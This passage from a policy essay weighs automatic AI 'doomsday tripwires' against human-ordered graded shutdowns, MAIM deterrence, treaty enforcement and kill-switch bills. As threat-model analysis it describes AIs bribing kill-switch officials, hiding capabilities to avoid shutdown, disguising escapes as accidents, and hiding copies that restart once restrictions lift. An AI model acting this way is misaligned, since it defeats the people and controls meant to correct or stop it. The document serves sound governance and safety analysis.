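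Another of Mohseni's results supports making the response automatic. A small group that controls something the AI needs can use that leverage to stay well off while everyone else becomes poorer. An AI could offer to keep the few officials who control a kill switch well off if they agree not to use it. If the response follows a public rule and nobody can call it off, those officials have nothing to offer in return.

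The paper also bears on what should trigger the device. If people halt any AI they find to be highly capable, every such AI has a reason to hide its abilities. This strengthens Schelling's case for tying a threat to visible acts, although an AI might try to hide those too.

The main limit on the threat is that it weakens as the AI grows. Suppose the AI's maximum output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the tripwire can still destroy only 30. The threatened loss falls from 30 per cent to 3 per cent, and people who need a quarter of the resources can no longer get them. They could manage on less than 3 per cent if *s* rose above 33, but Mohseni points out that people need land, food and energy, and that technology reduces the amounts only up to a point. Unless *s* rises that far, the threat has to grow with the AI, which means connecting the tripwire to more and more of the economy.

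Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and an AI in a strong position might offer little more than that. A doomsday tripwire makes failure worse for people as well as for the AI, since people would have to live through the blackout. The ideal threat would harm the AI greatly and people very little, so destroying a national grid is far from ideal. The model also applies only if an AI responds to threats, which experiments would have to test.

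### A break-even test

A bargaining model can show what a threat might achieve, but not whether a device that sometimes misfires is worth having. For that, a defender can compare the lives the device would save in an average year with the lives it would cost. Building it pays if

*q* · *d* · *L* > *f* · *C* + *e* · *L*

The values below are invented to show how the test works, and none of them is an estimate.

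| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Yearly chance of an AI takeover without the device | 0.1% |
| *d* | Fraction of takeovers the device prevents, by deterrence or containment | 10% |
| *L* | Lives lost in a takeover | 8 billion |
| *f* | Rate of false triggers | One in 50 years |
| *C* | Lives lost in one firing | 1 million |
| *e* | Yearly chance of catastrophe that the device adds | 0.005% |

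The device saves an average of 800,000 lives a year (0.1 per cent of 10 per cent of 8 billion). False triggers kill 20,000 people a year, and catastrophes that the device causes, for example by prompting an AI to attack early to disarm it, kill another 400,000. The device is worth building because it saves 380,000 more lives a year than it takes.

Now suppose that one firing would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, because hospitals, water and food supplies failed at the same time. False triggers would then kill an average of 16 million people a year, and the total harm would be about twenty times the benefit. With the other values unchanged, the device does more good than harm only if a firing kills fewer than 20 million people. If a firing killed 800 million, the device would have to misfire less than once in 2,000 years to meet that standard, and people have been building electronic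 systems for far less time than that.

A greater fear of AI does not necessarily justify the device. Axios notes that many people have put the odds of an AI doomsday in double digits. A 10 per cent chance spread over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, ten times the invented value of *q*. The device would then save an expected 8 million lives a year. That is far more than the expected deaths from the device if a firing kills 1 million people, but only about half of them if a firing kills 800 million. People who agree about the danger from AI can therefore disagree about the tripwire because they have different views of what a long blackout would do.

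The added risk, *e*, can make the device unjustifiable however little harm a false trigger does. Dividing both sides of the test by *L* gives *q* · *d* > *f* · *C*/*L* + *e*, so the device has to prevent more catastrophes than it causes. In the example, the yearly probability that it prevents a catastrophe is 0.01 per cent, and the probability that it causes one is half that. If *e* were also 0.01 per cent, the device would kill an average of 820,000 people a year to save 800,000.

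Some people would also count future generations in *L*. *C*/*L* would then be tiny, false triggers would hardly matter, and the answer would depend on which of two very small, unmeasured probabilities was larger. Whether to base the choice on such calculations at all is an ethical question.

The fraction prevented, *d*, should include only takeovers that nothing else would have stopped, so it is easy to overstate. Suppose that a shutdown ordered by people could prevent eight of every ten takeovers that the tripwire would prevent. The lives saved by the tripwire itself would then fall from 800,000 a year to 160,000, well below the 420,000 it would take even if a firing killed only 1 million people. A defender of the device has to show that hesitation, delay and manipulation would defeat the human-run shutdown much more often than two times in ten.

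## The case for aiming the threat at those who build AI

A threat against an AI depends on guesses about what it wants, whereas the interests of governments and companies are better understood. Governments and companies own things they would hate to lose and have long experience of threats and bargains, and diplomats can ask them what they intend. They can also hold back development before an AI escapes. Most writers who favour this approach would threaten states, because a state can stop the companies on its territory.

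### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and argue that capable rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage each other's projects before any state gained that control.

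In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the activity most worth deterring is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or produce an AI that nobody controls. Either would alarm other countries, including allies.

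States would escalate the sabotage in steps, beginning with espionage and covert interference, such as corrupting a training run. They could then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacentres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The early steps work like Schelling's instalments and also give the target a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to take several measures to keep this from turning into a war, in effect agreeing to stay vulnerable. States would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and keep talking as the technology changed. They would also learn to distinguish dangerous projects from datacentres that only run consumer services. They would build datacentres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections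 and devices that verify where chips are could later supplement spying.

MAIM is not a doomsday tripwire in the strict sense, because people decide at every step and the first damage falls on a rival. The danger to the society making the threat is the rival's response. The two most likely participants, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask whether MAIM is a prediction about what states will do or a recommendation. It is both a prediction that states will threaten a rival's AI project once they fear it enough and a recommendation that they organise those threats and preserve the vulnerability that makes them possible. A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on their post drew much the same distinction and conceded that the original paper could have been clearer. One can accept the prediction and still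 doubt that the result would be stable.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

The most systematic critique is MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping advanced AI development before it gets that far. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI discusses them in groups and does not mark each one as passed or failed, but its argument implies roughly these answers:

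| Condition | Does MAIM meet it? |
|---|---|
| The target cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because gradual progress could lead to the same place |
| The threatener can monitor the red line | No, at least not from abroad |
| The threatener can communicate the red line clearly | Only in part, because AI takes over research by degrees |
| The threatener is believably able to act | In part, because sabotage can delay a project but probably not stop it |
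| The threatener is believably willing to act | Uncertain, especially for open attacks |
| The penalty outweighs what the target would gain | Probably not, unless the threat extends beyond AI |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Largely, though fear could make leaders reckless |

MAIM does badly on the first three mainly because a recursion comes so late. A company may legitimately use AI to write software, and the same AI may soon be able to do research on its own. A rival that notices the change may have little time left to respond. Developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this with less access than the developers have.

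MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But if a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, it cannot make a precise threat until it has them. It could threaten something else, such as assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail, which other states would have good reason to resist.

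MIRI points out that developers watch a training run closely and can restore a saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the ones it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and belongs to many organisations, so operators might notice an attack and switch machines off before it spread. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. A few exercises are weak evidence about real governments, but the result fits the technical argument.

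Delay matters because of the difference between two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades the target that its attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the penalty would outweigh the gains from success. Suppose that a superintelligence project costs a state 10 units and would bring it 100 if it succeeded. A state that weighs only its expected gain will attempt the project whenever the chance of success is above one in ten. Even sabotage that cuts the chance from 80 to 50 per cent would not deter it. To deter the state, the threatener would have to add punishment, perhaps by attacking ports or power stations, and punishment is usually more likely than denial to lead to escalation. MIRI acknowledges that leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner than this arithmetic suggests.

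Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and his colleagues raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that obeys the threat loses its AI programme, but if it defies the threat, it loses the programme only if the sabotage works. In the threat game at the start, the company complied because that let it keep 5. If complying also left it with 0, it would have nothing to lose by defying the threat.

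Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply to especially risky methods, such as recursion, so that a state has a reason to choose safer ones. This answers the objection if the safer methods are still useful, because a state that complies then keeps much of what it had. The state must also believe that its rivals are avoiding recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because guarding against sabotage would divert money and people from research.

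### Visibility, red lines and escalation

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. They can most easily count things such as chips and datacentres, but those counts do not reveal a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, built for much less than comparable American models, senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. Progress can also be sudden, and it happens in many laboratories at once. Spying on all of them could itself provoke a crisis, because information about a rival's progress may also help the spy catch up.

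A state could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States responds with sabotage, and China retaliates. If the United States missed a real breakthrough, it might lose the chance to respond. A state that fears missing a breakthrough more than acting on a false alarm will strike on weaker evidence, which gives a rival that knows this a reason to strike first.

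Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that it comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They also think frontier projects are hard to hide, because the datacentres cost billions of dollars and give off a lot of heat, and security at most laboratories is lax. They say most forecasts put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

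The first part of this reply is incomplete. States may be tempted to attack each other's projects even without a doctrine, but a doctrine that makes sabotage respectable could lead them to act on that temptation more often. MAIM improves on an unmanaged race only if its talks and inspections prevent more mistaken attacks than its threats encourage. The DeepSeek case shows that governments can miss an important advance, but they might still notice thousands of AIs running a research programme, because that would need a lot of computing power.

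The dispute over red lines is partly about how precise a threat has to be. Wildeford and Delaney say MAIM invites salami tactics, because no single step towards superintelligence looks equivalent to a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable line and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. People also adjust their behaviour to laws that use vague words such as "reasonable".

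Both comparisons make MAIM look slightly better than it is. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, and no foreign company moves towards that result in its normal work. AI companies, by contrast, move towards automated research every time they give their systems more of the work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. No state is known to have treated any of these steps towards automation as a reason to attack. In the other comparison, a court can decide afterwards what was reasonable, but rival states have no such court.

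The objection about escalation is that a country threatened with sabotage may respond with a threat of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could go further by committing in advance to massive retaliation and hiding its AI progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

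Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence, and they expect international norms to shift as officials come to understand the stakes. They also object to judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so it doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't need certainty about who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project's owner from starting even if they would never learn who was responsible.

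But that last point is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, the first acts of sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack that looks like a hardware fault cannot do this. The rival has to recognise the attack for it to work as a warning, and then it knows whom to retaliate against.

Two later papers sharpen the question of whether anyone would strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

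*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If the strike has a 90 per cent chance of working, any prize above about 122 is enough. If the chance is 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Retaliation therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. The paper argues that the AI race has no equivalent. If the leader's AI obeys the leader, the follower ends up with almost nothing, and if it doesn't, the follower shares in the disaster.

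This supports MAIM's prediction that a state falling behind would be tempted to act, but it gives no reason to expect a peaceful outcome. A strike on datacentres also leaves the other side's nuclear weapons intact, so the attacker could still face nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Either government might still accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, and especially if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The threat would then be most believable when, according to MIRI, it may be too late to carry out.

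### Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, around things that are easier to monitor, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. States would detect violations sooner and have more time to stop them, but they would also give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal for enforcing such a line. In *TIME* magazine in 2023, he called for an international halt to frontier AI development and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) rejects some critics' reading of this as a call to bomb datacentres. Under the treaty he wants, the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs would sit in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision.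 States would destroy a datacentre with conventional weapons only if it was unsupervised and diplomacy had failed to close it. He opposes using nuclear weapons for this.

The proposal gives nobody a reason to attack the datacentres that operate legally today. Yudkowsky compares the force behind the treaty to the force behind tax law. People know the rule and who enforces it, and they can avoid punishment by paying. He wants the force behind the treaty's ban to be equally predictable and avoidable, and hopes nobody will have to use it.

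Yudkowsky also argues that private violence could not replace the treaty. If somebody attacked one laboratory, its staff and customers would move to others and Nvidia would sell its chips elsewhere. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would delay superintelligence slightly, but it would not save 5 per cent of humanity. His essay appeared after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, an attack Yudkowsky condemned. One reader replied that states can also use force capriciously, so it matters whether force follows known rules, not whether a government uses it. That is a fair point about the word "lawful", but the practical argument still holds, because an attack on one company would leave the others running.

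Yudkowsky's hardest example is North Korea, which he says is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret datacentre, he would have diplomats say that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the datacentre unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would not let fear of that response wreck an arrangement protecting all life on Earth. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when leaders misread warnings. On one view of history, Hitler took Britain's politeness in its warnings over Poland as a sign of weakness.

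In Schelling's terms, whether this is a warning or a threat depends on what the enforcing governments believe. If they are convinced that the datacentre could kill everyone, they would want to destroy it anyway, so their warning is credible without any special device. If they think the danger is remote, they are threatening to risk nuclear war over something they only half believe in. The example also puts the United States and China on the same side. If one of them left the treaty, the other would face much the same choice as under MAIM, although with an earlier and clearer red line.

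How much enforcement a ban would need depends on why states race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of when self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, cites earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so a ban needs a penalty large enough to cancel that advantage. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A ban might then rely mostly on inspections that reassured both sides, and the threat would matter mainly when trust broke down.

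Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, assumes that the temptation to cheat on a treaty would be tremendous. He proposes a public agreement to impose a penalty on any violator that exceeds what they gained by cheating. The penalty should exceed the gain because a violator might escape punishment, and a less certain penalty has to be larger to deter.

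However, it would be hard to punish a state that used superintelligence to dominate the world. Manheim also intends the agreement as a message to the future superintelligence about how to remedy the breach that created it. This removes the need for a human enforcer only if the AI cares what people agreed.

### A device that punishes its own builder

The proposal closest to a doomsday tripwire is "automatic degradation", from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure other countries, and so avoid a preventive war, if they feared that it would use powerful AI to destroy their independence. Under this proposal, one of their more speculative, a mechanism would lock or destroy some of the United States' own key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if credible evidence showed that it had launched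 a first strike. Their toy example is a kill switch that automatically cuts the power to crucial military datacentres.

Here the state threatens itself. The trigger is its own aggression rather than a runaway AI, but Patell and Guest note that the same design could enforce other commitments. In principle, a government might use it to enforce a promise not to start a recursion. The device would then punish AI's builders for starting one, before they lost control of the AI. Its sensors would still have to detect a recursion, which raises all the difficulties MIRI describes.

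In the paper's game, an aggressive government gains *V* by dominating its rival and loses *m* when the device fires, so it holds back only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If dominance is worth 100 and the device would destroy assets worth 60, the government still gains 40 by attacking. Agreeing to the device proves little about a government's intentions, because an aggressive one may also sign to avoid being attacked while it is still vulnerable. The device reassures the rival only if it would make an attack unprofitable even for an aggressive government.

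Powerful AI makes this hard to achieve. It could enormously increase the gains from dominance and make today's assets trivial by comparison, so a penalty that seems crushing when the parties agree on it might be bearable ten years later. Governments also change. Suppose the penalty would restrain the present leaders but not a more aggressive successor, and that a preventive war would do the rival 10 units of harm while domination would do it 100. The rival then does better by attacking now if it thinks the chance of such a successor taking power is above 10 per cent.

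Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under a UN Security Council resolution, any participant in the deal could report a serious breach. UN sanctions then came back automatically unless the Council passed a new resolution by a deadline to continue sanctions relief. Here too, the punishment followed unless people acted to prevent it. But the deal had safeguards that a device that destroyed datacentres might lack: a government had to make the complaint, diplomats had time to respond, and the Council could lift the sanctions again later.

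The Council can halt the process, which raises the question of whether automatic degradation should also have an override. A state that had gained overwhelming power might use an override to escape punishment, so its rivals would have no reason to trust the device. But if there were no override, a false alarm could disable the country's defences. Patell and Guest leave the question open. Giving rivals a veto over the override would prevent the state from using it alone, but a rival that had faked the alarm could then refuse to call off the punishment.

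An error would do less damage under a milder penalty, such as locking the datacentres for a month instead of destroying them, but an aggressor might be willing to wait a month. Patell and Guest discuss an alternative in which the United States keeps many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. People would judge whether a breach had occurred, but the United States might be able to take the chips back by force.

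Even with a perfect trigger, the state could get around the device by building new AI systems or weapons without it. Patell and Guest suggest that the trigger might also cover such attempts, but they regard that as much more speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and say it is "far from obvious" that it should.

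## The case for a shutdown that people order step by step

Supporters of a graded shutdown would let machines carry out a stop that does little harm and that engineers can soon reverse. They want a person to order any response that would seriously hurt the public, and only when milder measures have failed or clearly would fail.

The main argument for a shutdown that people order step by step is that few emergencies call for a blackout. If an AI agent gets online from a test environment, someone needs to stop that agent. A government whose only tool was a set of explosive charges under its transformers would have to wreck the country or do nothing.

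### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this view to runaway AI. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so he wants governments to prevent such cases. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the AI is resisting.

People can lose control of AI by accident, without any AI trying to escape. For example, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow and use up electricity or money that everyone needs. Breaking the links between them ends the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, installed in advance and quick to reset. A compromised breaker should disconnect the AI by default.

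He recommends escalating step by step against an adversarial AI, one that deliberately undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do. Officials authorise each step, with more senior officials authorising the more severe ones, and keep it in place until they have verified that the AI is no longer a threat. He borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate and settle who may authorise each step.

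The response to an accident can be automated, but there are two reasons to leave the response to a hostile AI to people, even though the AI could deceive or outpace them. A breaker that resets quickly could release an AI that is still hostile, and the strongest measures against such an AI would turn a false alarm into a disaster.

Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes:

| Class | What the response disrupts | If the AI is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
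|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single datacentre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Some critical infrastructure | Shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

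A Class 2 response would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher accepts catastrophic collateral damage at this level, but only to prevent something worse, such as humanity's imminent loss of power to AI. He wants extremely strong evidence and the highest political authorisation first. A Class 2 response could do as much harm as a doomsday tripwire, but people would order it themselves after trying other measures.

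He doesn't explain how officials would detect and verify an incident, and he admits that the boundaries between classes are vague. These are serious gaps, because officials need to know whether an AI is resisting before they can choose a response. A capable AI might make its escape look like an accident to get the response that resets quickly.

### How sure officials need to be

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures once the incident has done roughly as much damage as the measures would do. Allowing for uncertainty makes the advantage of small steps clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *H* the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, and *C* the harm the response would do. If the response is certain to work, it is worth ordering when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

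Suppose a runaway AI would do $10 trillion of damage. These costs are invented:

| Response | Cost | Worth ordering if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one datacentre | $10 million | One in a million |
| Shut down a cloud provider's regional datacentres | $10 billion | One in 1,000 |
| Black out a country | $2 trillion | One in five |

An official who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an emergency can order the first two steps at once, then use the time to investigate. If a blackout were her only option, she would have to wait until the probability reached 20 per cent.

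However, a step-by-step shutdown assumes that every step would work. If the AI has already spread, isolating one datacentre may only alert it that people have noticed. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has just become independent but still relies on machines that people can identify. A cautious first step could waste that period, so officials may sometimes have to skip the less drastic steps.

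The people who order a shutdown also have to decide when to restore service. An AI that survives the shutdown could start again when the power returns, so Gruetzemacher wants people to eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions. In his example, an AI has hidden its files across many consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When the program detects signs that people are lifting the restrictions, it restarts the AI, which now has information about why its first attempt failed.

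He thinks the only sure protection is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, perhaps by restoring power but not networks. He doubts that governments would do this unless the incident had come close to destroying humanity. A shutdown that engineers could easily reverse can therefore still last a long time, because officials are afraid to reverse it.

### Reactors, stock markets and grids

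Society already relies on automatic emergency stops. Gruetzemacher mentions systems that rapidly shut down nuclear reactors, rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply, and equipment that disconnects parts of a power grid when its frequency becomes abnormal. A supporter of doomsday tripwires could cite these as evidence that people will accept a drastic response without a human decision.

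These stops are acceptable largely because they do little damage. In an emergency shutdown, control rods enter the reactor core and end the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling, but the plant has systems for that, and other power stations can normally replace the lost electricity. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts stock trading for 15 minutes. Investors still own their shares, and most trades can wait. Since a false alarm does little harm, engineers and regulators can set the trigger to act on early signs of trouble.

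A national grid has no comparable safe state. Hospitals and water pumps need it all the time, no second grid can take over, and many power stations need outside electricity to restart. When the frequency falls too far, the grid's protective equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing, whereas a doomsday tripwire would bring down the whole grid on purpose.

The comparison does support automatic stops for a single AI service or datacentre, as long as its users have something to fall back on. Fewer users may have a fallback in future. If hospitals, banks and power companies all came to depend on one AI model, switching it off could do some of the same damage as a blackout. Backup systems would limit the damage from shutting down a single service.

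### Preparation as a deterrent

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience could itself deter a hostile AI. Measures such as food reserves, secure medical supplies and backup power would reduce the harm from a shutdown, so leaders would be more willing to order one. An AI considering a takeover would then have more reason to expect a shutdown.

He would also close off the AI's most reliable ways to gain power. Robots could stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly authorised them. Large power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could bypass, and require two people to authorise a restart. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it.

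The earlier threat game shows why this might work without a precommitment device. Suppose that backup power and food reserves raised the government's payoff for cutting the grid from 1 to 3, above the 2 it gets by yielding. The government would then prefer to cut the grid if the company defied it. The company could predict this and would comply. The reserves would turn the threat into what Schelling calls a warning, while leaving the government free to choose.

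Resilience has another advantage over a doomsday tripwire, because food reserves also help in ordinary disasters and cannot go off by mistake. But Gruetzemacher gives no experimental evidence for his argument about deterrence, which applies only to an AI that plans ahead and would lose something in a shutdown. He acknowledges that an AI that expected people to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Most of the preparations are also missing, and he says no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

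### Narrow and blunt switches

The steps can be much finer than three classes. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) describe interventions at every level from chips to software, with narrow and blunt options at each. For example, a network operator could block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a datacentre operator could disconnect one chip or the entire site.

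If a criminal is misusing a commercial AI model, blocking an address or restricting access to the model may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Whoever gives the order has to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who can carry it out. The company that developed the AI may not be able to, because someone else may own the datacentre or network. The person giving the order also needs a way to check that the measure worked.

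Officials can prepare by keeping an up-to-date list of operators and agreeing on how to confirm an order, but they cannot know in advance where an escaped AI will be.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt dangerous AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want an eventual halt, but argue that even people who disagree should want humanity to be able to stop. The monitoring and enforcement this ability requires could also help against terrorism and international instability.

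This off switch is mainly a way to stop people from building a dangerous AI, and it would not necessarily stop one that had escaped. It would still help with containment, because a government that monitors large concentrations of AI chips has a better idea of what to shut down. Barnett and Scher also ask what emergency plan would limit the immediate harm and help people learn the right lessons. Any such plan must balance false alarms against missed emergencies, and graded steps let officials set that balance separately at each level. They can tolerate many false alarms that briefly isolate a datacentre, but hardly any that black out a country.

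### Bills and orders

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would turn some of these ideas into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It was still in committee in mid-September.

Lieu's published text, dated ten days before the bill was introduced, covers companies that offer others access to an AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It applies only if the computing power used to develop the system cost more than $100 million. The Department of Homeland Security could update these definitions every year. Companies would have to be able to suspend users' access, stop the system from running and shut it down completely.

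The government could order a company to act after any of these incidents, if it happened outside structured testing:

- The AI interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
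- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two conditions are broad, and an AI's intentions are hard to observe. Schelling advised tying threats to visible acts, which would be a strong reason to keep these conditions out of an automatic device. They are less dangerous here because the Secretary of Homeland Security would judge each case, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the response would have to be proportionate.

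A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also appeal to a federal court. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Companies would have to preserve the files that make up the AI model so that investigators could study it.

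The emergency power covers only the company and its own systems. It would not authorise anyone to cut off a power grid or pursue copies of the AI on stolen servers, so it mostly fits Gruetzemacher's Class 0. The bill's coverage of the company's own systems also has gaps. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill. But the break-in began during cybersecurity tests, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. A court might decide that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents got out. The bill also seems to leave out AI that a company uses only internally.

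The Senate has a proposal of its own, S. 5417, which Feldgoise and colleagues list among recent attempts to require AI kill switches.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. But on 18 September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* that the order did not itself require a shutoff.

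The resulting proposals would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would use this power when a company refused to contain its AI, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut those systems down. These are still recommendations, and legislators cannot introduce bills to enact them until 7 December.

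Supporters of a kill switch in Britain proposed an amendment covering datacentres, but the government rejected the idea in September 2026. Hale (2026) reports the rejection in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, a headline quotation that ends "created in the US". A British switch could stop datacentres in Britain, but not an AI running in America. A Californian law would reach more of the leading companies, although not their foreign rivals.

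### If the order comes too late or never

All these proposals depend on someone giving the order in time. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that people might have to decide before they have all the information. *What even is an AI kill switch?* also quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, who says a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", but that companies have little incentive to use one because a shutdown would disrupt their business and help their competitors. Supporters of the tripwire base their arguments about will and speed on the same problems.

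A law can change a company's incentive to keep an AI system on. A company that earns $500 million a year from the system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would be more than it could gain by leaving the system running. But a company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, and might prefer to pay the fine. Congress could prevent this by tying the fine to revenue.

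Clear authority also saves time. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities. The episode shows that officials will sometimes act against a leading company, even without a law for the purpose. It is weaker evidence about a runaway AI, because Anthropic still controlled the models and could comply.

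Drills could shorten the delay further. In OpenAI's September incident, a faulty automatic stop left staff to end the run by hand after two and a half hours. A realistic drill might have exposed the fault beforehand. If practice reduced the delay to 15 minutes, even a perfect automatic device would save only 15 minutes, a much weaker reason to give up human judgment. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system."

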